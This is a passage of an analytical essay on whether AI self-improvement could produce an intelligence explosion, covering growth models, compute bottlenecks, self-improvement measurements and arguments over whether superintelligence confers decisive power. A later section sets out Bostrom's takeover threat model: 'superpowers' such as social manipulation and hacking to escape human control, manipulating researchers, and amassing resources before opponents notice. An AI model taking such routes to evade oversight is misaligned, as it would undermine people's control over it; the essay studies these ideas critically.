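Some critics think that intelligence is not the kind of thing that can explode. According to Chalmers, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen emphasises that human intelligence depends on having a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasises that it depends on culture. Chalmers replies that engineers could give an AI both, by putting it in a robot among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings along with its brain. This would take more computing power, but he thinks the argument would otherwise still hold. Heylighen also suggests that an AI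 without a rich environment would lack values, which could slow the explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers gives the same reply.

The reply is a convincing defence of the possibility of human-level AI, but a less convincing one of rapid growth. A robot that learns by handling objects can't learn faster than the objects move. Forethought calls the time one turn of the feedback loop takes its "generation time". If this time can't fall below some minimum, capabilities could still grow faster than any exponential, as long as the gains got large enough. But they could not reach infinity in a finite time, as they do in Chalmers's example, where infinitely many generations fit into four years.

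*Against the singularity hypothesis* lists Nunn and the philosopher Jesse Prinz among those who doubt the concept of general intelligence. The version of the argument with G and H is the best answer to that doubt. Chalmers's direct reply to Prinz (2012) addresses a different objection. Prinz used Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation to suggest a defeater, which is that the beings running the simulation would destroy us before we built anything that threatened them. Chalmers answered that such beings would probably leave most of their simulations unobserved and take precautions against leaks, so we would pose little danger to them.

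*The Singularity, Again*, a post on the Philosophy of Brains blog, reports a comment by someone called Ned, probably the philosopher Ned Block, that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. The version with G and H partly answers this objection, because it needs only one trick that builds better versions of itself. But if designing AI requires many of these tricks, a machine that improved at only one would soon be held back by the others.

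The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is situational, meaning that a mind works as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and their tools, so improving the mind alone soon runs into limits elsewhere in the system. Chalmers's reply to Heylighen only partly answers this objection, because supplying the other parts does not make them improve as fast as the mind does.

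By 2019, according to Forethought, Chollet was arguing that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so a measure of it should account for the data and computing power a system uses. On this view, a machine that programs better only because it has ten times the computing power may not be more intelligent. It could still write better code for its successor, so changing the definition does not refute the argument about G.

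Another objection is mathematical. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) defines a measure of intelligence on which no single machine can design a more intelligent one, assuming that the designer would know the new machine's code and know that its mathematical beliefs are true. The result does not entirely rule out an explosion if several machines work together. The assumption is also demanding, since a developer who trains a system on data usually has no proof that everything it believes is true. The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord similarly argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that more intelligence does not require a more powerful class. If human brains are ordinary computers, mice and Einstein already belong to the same class, and nothing suggests that humans are near the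 top of it.

### Speed without more intelligence

Hutter agrees with Chalmers on most points but says in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" the question of what intelligence is. Hutter's own concern is that faster computers can produce a speed explosion without making anyone more intelligent. He imagines a society of simulated people whose computers become more powerful. If the people and their world sped up equally, they would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. People outside would eventually be unable to follow events in the simulation.

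If only the people sped up, they would have more time to think between observations. They would probably make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn by thinking about the same information. If the extra computing power went into adding more people, no individual would become more intelligent. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter doesn't think this is certain to continue as the population grows.

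Chalmers thinks participants would probably notice the speed-up, because they could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up. He agrees that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us, even if those geniuses could have had every thought it had. Chalmers uses this example to argue that even if machines could not get much cleverer than we are, greater speed and numbers could bring about something close to a singularity.

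A speed explosion also avoids most of the problems of measurement, because we can time a computer and count copies of a program without a theory of intelligence. Forethought points out that some recent economic models of self-improving AI do something similar by modeling growth in computational efficiency, which is how much research work AI systems can get from a given amount of computing power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. It also treats the models as something of a lower bound, since the same systems could work on becoming more intelligent as well. These models need no scale of intelligence, but they do need the extra AI workers to be useful, and a million copies of a system that can't solve some problem may still not solve it.

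### Whether skill at AI research is such a capacity

Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for a capacity that improves itself. Chalmers's example, programming, is only part of that skill. A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether a good result is a fluke. If people still had to make those judgments, a machine that programmed twice as well as its predecessor might not be able to build a successor that doubled that ability again.

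AI research also involves many feedback loops, which run at different speeds. Forethought lists several, including loops in which AI systems design better chips, make training cheaper or more effective, adjust their own internal settings, or improve the software around them. A new generation of chips could take years, while a change to the surrounding software might take much less time.

AI systems have already helped with some of this work, for example by finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation they rely on heavily. A faster method reduces the computation that later systems need, but it doesn't necessarily make them better researchers. A capacity that amplified itself would have to produce systems proportionately better at finding the next improvement.

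Skill at AI research would meet Chalmers's first condition if people could build machines better at it than they are. The second condition is harder to meet because an improved researcher may face harder problems than its predecessor did. Thorstad concentrates his objections on this second condition.

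## Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

Economists and philosophers who argue about this condition mostly ask how much research it takes to improve AI software by a given amount, and whether better software speeds up that research more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Answering these questions doesn't require measuring how intelligent a system is.

Software is usually measured by its algorithmic efficiency. If developers needed 1,000 chip-hours last year to train a model to some standard and need only 500 this year, their algorithms have become twice as efficient. One possible standard is how well GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicted text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Unlike IQ, algorithmic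 efficiency has a ratio scale, so "twice as efficient" has a definite meaning. But it only measures how much computation developers need to reach a fixed standard, and a model that needs a 700th as much computation to train is not 700 times better at anything.

### A model of research that feeds on itself

The economist Charles Jones published a model of invention in 1995 that researchers now apply to AI software. With the units chosen to keep the formula simple, it is:

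$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the level of the software, measured by its algorithmic efficiency, and $\dot A$ is how fast that level is rising. The left-hand side is therefore the growth rate, as a proportion of the current level.
- $L$ is the amount of research labour.
- $\lambda$ is how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because large groups repeat each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes growth 1.74 times faster, and if it is 0.5, only 1.41 times faster.
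- $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the same researchers produce growth only 71 per cent as fast once the software has doubled, and if it is 0.8, only 57 per cent as fast.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down whenever $\beta$ is above zero. But suppose that AI systems can do all of the research and that the number of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so $L$ rises in step with $A$. Putting $A$ in place of $L$ gives:

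$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = A^{\lambda} A^{-\beta} = A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If $\lambda$ is smaller, growth slows down. If they are equal, growth stays at a constant rate.

The time it takes the software to double from any level $A$ follows from the same equation. Writing $k$ for $\lambda - \beta$, it is:

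$$\int_A^{2A} \frac{dx}{x^{1+k}} = \frac{1-2^{-k}}{k}\, A^{-k}$$

Each time $A$ doubles, this time changes by a factor of $2^{-k}$. When $\lambda$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.5, every doubling takes 81 per cent as long as the one before. When the two values are the other way round, every doubling takes 23 per cent longer. Here are the results in months if the first doubling takes a year:

| Doubling | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
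|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 5th | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| 10th | 1.8 | 12 | 78 |
| All ten together | 56 | 120 | 363 |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times more efficient. That takes less than five years in the first case and about thirty in the last. In the first case, infinitely many more doublings would follow within the next eight months. That is physically impossible, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

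Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not show that growth would slow down, because the number of researchers could be rising faster than the difficulty of the research.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that growth would accelerate for long. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines could come close to the human level, so his objections are only about growth.

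Thorstad begins by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic, and the case where $\lambda$ is 0.8 is another example. Thorstad points out that very fast growth often ends. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that in 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to it that became infinite by 2026. In the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. The population example is a good reason not to extend a curve indefinitely, but we can't infer from it when growth in AI would level off.

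Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars that companies spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. According to Bloom and colleagues (2020), whose figures he uses, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

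This example is less damaging to the idea of an explosion than it looks. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each one required only about 15 per cent more research than the one before, which means that $\beta$ was about a fifth of $\lambda$ in the growth model. If each doubling had also doubled the number of chip designers, progress would have accelerated. Thorstad is right that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't make the remaining ideas easier to find. Unlike human designers, though, AI researchers might multiply as chips improve.

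The same history does undermine one of Bostrom's arguments. He claimed that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of systems every 18 months, which would mean that cleverer designers could go faster still. Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, explains that the effort had not been constant, since growing investment in research kept the doublings going.

Another reason for doubt is that growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy goes through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Software has limits too. Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code running at 50 per cent efficiency can only ever get twice as fast, though other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may continue to. As with Chalmers's argument, such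 limits matter only if they are near.

Of Thorstad's arguments, the one about transistors depends most on what "intelligence" means. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which many people would find hard to believe. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He also cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

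The chess and Go results raise the problem with Elo ratings again, since a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to find a measure on which performance grows exponentially. The odds of winning are one, but nobody has shown that they measure intelligence better than ratings do. The growth model avoids this dispute because doubling efficiency gives developers twice as many AI researchers, each as capable as before, so nobody has to decide whether intelligence has doubled.

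### When part of the work can't go faster

Thorstad's remaining reason is bottlenecks, a point he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If one tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can go at most ten times faster.

For example, suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which the researchers spend 90 thinking and writing code and 10 waiting for a model to train. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, only about five times faster overall. If AI does that part a thousand times faster, the project still takes slightly more than 10 days. Any further improvement in thinking or coding saves almost no time unless someone finds a way to shorten the wait.

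A tenfold limit would still allow ten years of progress in one year. The slow part can also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which only humans can do some tasks, and the share of these tasks shrinks as the technology improves. If the slow part fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. But the model leaves out, by design, delays from a shortage of computing power for training and experiments, and those delays could be the slowest part.

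Whether computing power is a serious bottleneck depends on whether extra thinking can replace it. Researchers with plenty of time could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But they might still have to test an idea at full size to find out whether it works.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the title's question by looking at how much computing power and research labor AI companies buy. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing power, companies have a reason to use more computing power and fewer researchers. The "elasticity of substitution", or $\sigma$, measures how far they do this. If $\sigma$ is above 1, computing power and researchers can largely replace each other, and if it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other.

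Their data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024. In their first model, $\sigma$ is 2.58, which means that a company would use about six times as much computing power per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of computing power. If so, a shortage of computing power need not stop an intelligence explosion.

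The second model accounts for the growing size of the best AI systems. An experiment on a system of nearly the largest size now uses far more computing power than it did ten years ago, so Whitfill and Wu count how many such experiments a company can run. In this model, $\sigma$ is −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not improve the software at all.

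The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu assume an AI that can fully replace human researchers, and ask when this would lead to an explosion with a fixed supply of chips. If $\sigma$ is above 1, $\lambda$ must exceed $\beta$, as before. If $\sigma$ is below 1, $\beta$ must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

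They don't say which estimate is right. The first is based on better data. But if the first model were correct, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they used a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 to assume that it was always a third of the amount that companies used for training. An error in this ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but it could badly distort the second estimate if the ratio had changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of the computing power for research and development and final training runs only 10 per cent. The two figures may count different things, but outsiders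 don't know the ratio well enough to be confident that it has stayed the same.

### A weaker version of the hypothesis

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) replied to Thorstad and other critics by distinguishing a weak and a strong version of the singularity hypothesis, the idea that rapid progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The strong version requires demanding assumptions about growth, like the ones Thorstad attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it, and faces less convincing objections.

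Automation could change the pace of AI research in several ways. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers separately how large the initial speed-up would be, whether progress would accelerate afterwards, how sudden the change would be, how fast progress could eventually become and where it would level off.

Suppose automation makes research ten times faster at the start, and that $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.8, so every doubling takes longer than the last. The first doubling would take 1.2 months instead of 12, and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement in software, would take about three years instead of thirty. Progress would slow down throughout, but developers would still have only about three years to deal with that improvement.

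This reply works well against the argument that ideas get harder to find, but less well against the argument about bottlenecks, because bottlenecks could limit the initial speed-up as well as what comes after. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the initial speed-up would be large because, soon after AI could do all the research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If most of those automated researchers had to wait for experiments to finish, their numbers would matter much less.

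Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, using evidence about past progress in machine learning and their own mathematical model. They assume that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the effective computing power available. One critic objected that copies of a single system would share the same blind spots, and that asking a chatbot for research ideas five times doesn't give ideas five times as good.

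Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about a talented engineer called Ava. If a company could copy her, that would help it more than hiring the same number of other engineers, since the more engineers it hired, the further their average ability would fall below hers. Her copies could also retrain and come up with different ideas. The critic accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a disaster because they would all make the same mistakes.

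In the growth model, this is a disagreement about $\lambda$, which measures how much extra researchers help. If near-identical AI copies often had the same ideas, $\lambda$ would be lower for AI researchers than for humans. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a fall in $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 0.4 would turn accelerating growth into slowing growth. Estimates based on human researchers can't rule this out, because human researchers differ from one another far more than copies of an AI would.

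*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence on returns to software research as mixed, but says the returns could plausibly be high enough for hyperbolic growth.

### Measuring the feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI is already improving itself fast enough for progress to accelerate. Cunningham works at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. The paper defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that would continue even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stopped growing. It points out, against Good, that progress could slow down even with AI doing all the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

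The loop they measure has three parts:

1. More research effort makes software more efficient. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues take a 1 per cent increase in effort to bring a 1 per cent increase in efficiency.
2. More efficient software makes AI systems more capable. The measure here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency becomes about 2.7 times greater.
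3. More capable AI systems add to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on how much.

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is more than 1. The first two are 1 and 6.5, so the third has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Those 16 points would have had to make research more than nine times as productive to meet the threshold. In a survey, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the self-improvement loop is not currently strong enough to meet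 the threshold, though it seems to be getting stronger.

This calculation uses a single index of capability only to connect software to research, so the index doesn't have to be a good measure of intelligence. If every point on the index became two points, the second number would double, the third would halve, and the product would stay the same.

The inputs are much less certain. The figure for growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 study, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency rises tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If research effort were still only tripling, Ho's figure would lower the threshold to between 7 and 8 per cent per point, and Anthropic's 9 per cent would be above it. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share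 of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Some other evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. Favaro and Clark, both of Anthropic, compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. The Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the humans 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. The study compared individual decisions, so it doesn't show how much faster a whole research programme would go.

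Most of the evidence against acceleration concerns computing power. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5 times a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Some improvements may therefore help only in larger training runs. In that case, a fixed supply of chips would eventually stop AI systems from improving, however good their software ideas were.

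Developers' supply of chips and data isn't fixed, however. Better AI brings in more money to pay for more of both, which leads to better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) models research in several connected sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and finds that automation can offset diminishing returns. Feedback loops that involve building things are slower than those that involve only software, and they depend on people outside the companies. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

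Forecasts about self-improvement sometimes seem to conflict because they are about different parts of the process. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the typical superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) gave an 8 per cent chance. Clark was forecasting automation and the study's participants were forecasting speed, so both could be reasonable.

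### Acceleration in narrow abilities

Cunningham and colleagues also consider what would happen if AI became much better at improving algorithms but not much better at other things. They divide capabilities into narrow ones, which help with AI research, and broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones affect whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself.

Some people think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because AI improves most easily at tasks where answers are quick and easy to check. A program can measure whether a new algorithm is faster within minutes, but it takes much longer to find out whether a plan for a merger or a peace treaty was a good one. On this view, AI could make rapid progress in software, games and mathematics while improving only slowly at tasks whose results are harder to check.

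Even the narrow acceleration might be short. Suppose a training process has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's computing use to almost nothing would nearly double the efficiency of the whole process, but progress would then stop until somebody improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

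They don't rule out a narrow acceleration turning into a broad one. For instance, an AI system working only to improve benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that could learn new skills from very little data, which would help with almost everything. Without such a discovery, machines could become far better than people at AI research while making ordinary progress in persuasion or military strategy.

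## From being smarter to having decisive power

An AI that was far better than people at AI research, but ordinary at persuasion and war, would not yet be able to dominate anyone. Bostrom and Chalmers both respond that one strong skill can produce others. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives the example of an AI that uses its research skills to build itself social skills.

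Bostrom picks out six tasks that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world, and says an AI that greatly excels at one of them has a "superpower". The right-hand column below adds some of what each task requires besides good thinking.

| Task | What it would be for | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Chips, electricity, time for experiments |
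| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Accurate information about opponents |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support | A way to reach people, and some of their trust |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping control | A network connection and flaws in the target's software |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Laboratories, materials and factories |
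| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on taking over | Customers and somewhere to keep the money |

One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* thought that intelligence amplification was the most important of the six, but that others might be enough to start the process. An AI that was superb at manipulation could get human researchers to improve it. One that was only average at persuasion could pay them to do so with money it had earned or stolen.

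These conversions are plausible, but each depends on something in the right-hand column. For instance, an AI that wants to hire people needs a way to pay them. The superpowers are also relative to other agents. An AI with a hacking superpower would lose it if the companies it targeted had equally good defensive software, even if its own skills stayed the same.

### How much a head start is worth

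In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one project gets far enough ahead to dominate the others depends largely on the speed of the intelligence explosion. If AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any rival has started. If the transition takes decades, several projects could go through it at the same time.

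Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If the number of AI researchers each can run doubles every year, the leader has 1.4 times as many as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as many, and if it doubles every week, 67 million times as many. The same head start could therefore be minor or overwhelming, depending on who is right in the dispute about accelerating progress.

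The leader might also be a country. The journalist Derek Thompson describes the possibility that the first country to develop self-improving AI would gain a lasting advantage in global power. A country already has an army, a treasury and courts, so better AI could give it a decisive advantage much more easily than an AI that started with nothing could gain one.

### When only one input grows

In 2009 Bostrom wrote that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. If he is right, adding intelligence would bring large gains even if money, equipment, allies, time and legal authority stayed the same. The step from superintelligence to decisive power depends on this premise or something close to it.

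A simple example shows how much this assumes. Suppose that a shipyard's output, $Y$, depends on two inputs. One is thinking, $T$, which covers design and planning. The other is equipment, $E$, which here includes the steel, the cranes and the money to pay for them. Each input starts at 1, and the formula is:

$$Y = \left(0.3\,T^{\rho} + 0.7\,E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

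The weights of 0.3 and 0.7 are invented. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is the measure that Whitfill and Wu estimated for researchers and computing power, and here it describes how easily thinking can replace equipment. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $Y = T^{0.3}E^{0.7}$. If the yard gets more thinking but no more equipment, its output changes as follows:

| Thinking | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
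|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.43 | 7.9 | 104 |

More thinking helps in every case, but when $\sigma$ is 0.5, even unlimited thinking would never raise output by more than 43 per cent.

Now suppose a rival yard has ordinary planners but ten times the equipment. To match its output, the first yard would need about 37 times as much thinking if $\sigma$ is 2 and about 215 times as much if $\sigma$ is 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, no amount of thinking would be enough. The standard argument requires something like the $\sigma = 2$ case, at least for the activities that decide who has power.

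The returns to intelligence probably vary from one activity to another. Someone looking for flaws in a piece of software needs little besides a computer and time, so extra thinking might replace almost everything else. It would probably replace much less in shipbuilding, which also needs steel, workers and shipyards. One number is therefore unlikely to describe these returns, just as a mind's abilities are hard to sum up in one score.

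A defender of the argument could reply that the other inputs wouldn't stay fixed, because a brilliant planner would get more of them. Bostrom's six tasks are largely ways of doing this. Hacking and economic productivity bring in money and hardware, and social manipulation brings in allies. This is a good reply, but accumulating resources takes time. Suppose an AI controls a million dollars and its opponents control a billion. If the AI's money grows by 20 per cent a year and theirs by 5 per cent, it will need about 52 years to catch up. If its money doubles every year instead, it will need about 11. In either case its opponents would have a chance to notice and take the money away.

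Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, separates two easily confused ideas. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to gain an even larger share, as rich investors often do. That would favour humans, who start with nearly all the control. The second is that the more intelligent side will gain ground even if it starts with less of everything else. The risk argument requires the second idea, and Grace says she doesn't know of a reason to believe it.

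### Humans and chimpanzees

The usual reason for believing that greater intelligence would bring decisive power is Bostrom's comparison between humans and other apes. He argues that a fairly small difference between their brains produced an enormous difference in power, and that the next step up in intelligence could do the same.

Grace thinks this explanation of human success is wrong. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the discoveries he inherited from everyone who lived between them, and from the banks, shops and internet that help him cooperate with strangers. Grace concedes that intelligence produced much of this inheritance, but it was the intelligence of a very large number of people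 over a very long time.

The economist Glen Weyl argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system that includes people and their environment, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025).

We can test the two readings by varying brains and culture separately. Alice and Bob have similar brains but very different cultures, and Bob has far more power. The opposite case is a similar culture with different brains. In the twentieth century, psychologists raised several infant chimpanzees in their own homes, and the animals picked up household habits but hardly any speech. So human brains seem to be necessary for human power, but they were not enough to give Alice much of it.

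Bostrom could accept all this. He wrote in 2009 that our brains are responsible for complex social organization and for the accumulation of scientific and technical advances. The disagreement is about what further gains in intelligence would do. Perhaps the important change was that our ancestors became able to share what they learned and build on it. If so, an AI trained on human writing might not get a similar jump from becoming somewhat more intelligent, because it can already draw on much of what people have learned. Grace adds that even if one development between chimpanzees and humans was especially powerful, AI researchers might not find the equivalent just as their systems pass human level.

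The two readings lead to different predictions about AI. If individual intelligence matters most, a single system clearly smarter than any person should be able to gain great power, even with few resources and no allies. If culture and cooperation matter more, the same system working alone would do little better than Alice. Its power would depend on its access to people's knowledge and tools, its position in society, and how many other systems worked with it.

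Grace concludes that the mistake of crediting human success to individual intelligence rather than culture may make little difference to whether AI could outcompete us. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily do better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and coordinating with each other. They might miss some things that people learn by watching others or working in a factory, but they could learn these too if people gave them the same opportunities. The cultural explanation does suggest that people could limit AI's power by withholding legal rights, jobs and bank accounts.

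### How far intelligence beats other advantages

Grace also looks at whether the more intelligent side wins control, and finds that it often doesn't. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't control them. Among people, someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and elected politicians are only slightly smarter on average than other people.

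Grace uses figures from chess to dispute the usual answer that humans are too similar in ability for these comparisons to reveal much. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. If these rough figures are right, human ability varies widely.

I don't think the comparison with gnats is strong evidence, because elephants have no use for control over gnats. The evidence about income is better, but it comes from societies where police and courts prevent clever people from taking whatever they can. It shows that intelligence brings modest rewards to people who mostly follow the rules. It applies less directly to an AI that stole money, though police and courts would try to stop the AI too.

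Grace's argument about technology is stronger. An AI twice as smart as any human would not have technology twice as good. Like everyone else, it would have to buy technology that society had developed, though it could afford more of it. She points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, working on it. So we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons than a whole society can.

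She allows an exception for mathematics problems that no human can solve. Humanity as a whole can't solve these either, so the first AI that can is ahead of everyone. A single superior mind has a greater advantage the more success depends on a few exceptional ideas rather than a lot of ordinary work.

People will also have AI tools of their own. Grace notes that a machine that made art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. An independent AI might still have an edge in fast-moving situations because it wouldn't have to consult a tool, but that delay would hardly matter for a large decision that takes weeks.

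Grace tests the whole argument by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power, and can do things far beyond any individual, yet we don't generally expect them to destroy humanity. Someone might reply that people make up corporations and can restrain them, or that corporations are not smart enough. Grace argues that the case for AI risk must then include those differences explicitly, because greater ability and bad goals alone would also imply that corporations will destroy humanity.

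She still takes the danger seriously. She thinks the outcome depends partly on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it goes towards gaining power. If all the systems together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilizations.

### Reasoning about power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan suggest dropping intelligence from the argument. They write that what matters is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, they reject a single scale of intelligence, especially for comparing species. Modern humans hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors, but modern technology has made them powerful enough to change the climate. In that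 sense we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

This changes how they think about self-improvement. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later explanation of the essay, states that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, and should be. An AI that rewrote its own code a thousand times would still need someone to give it access to a power station or a bank. Their argument is similar to the shipyard example, except that they also think people can deliberately control the fixed inputs.

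Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect AI to leave humans far behind at most mental tasks that matter in the real world. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These abilities bear on two of the six tasks Nick Bostrom lists in *Superintelligence*, strategizing and social manipulation. If either prediction proved wrong, their case for steady human control would be weaker, though a very persuasive AI would still need to reach the right people.

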